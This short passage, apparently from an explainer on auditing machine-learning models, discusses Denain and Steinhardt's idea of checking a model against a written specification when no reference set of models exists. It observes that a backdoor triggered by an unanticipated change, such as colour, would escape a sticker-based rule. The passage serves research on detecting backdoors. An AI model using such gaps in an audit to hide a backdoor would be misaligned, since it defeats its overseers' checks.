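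Sometimes there is no suitable reference set. Denain and Steinhardt give the example of a large new model, which will differ from older models in many ways that don't matter. They suggest replacing the idea of an anomaly with "deviation from a specification", where a specification is a statement of what the model should or should not do. One specification might be that adding a small sticker to a photograph must never change the model's answer. An auditor could then look for violations in a single model, without comparing it to others.

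However, someone has to write the specification, and it will only cover faults they thought of. A rule about stickers would not catch a backdoor that responds to a change in colour. Researchers would still need some models that meet the specification, to find out how often a method reports violations that aren't there.
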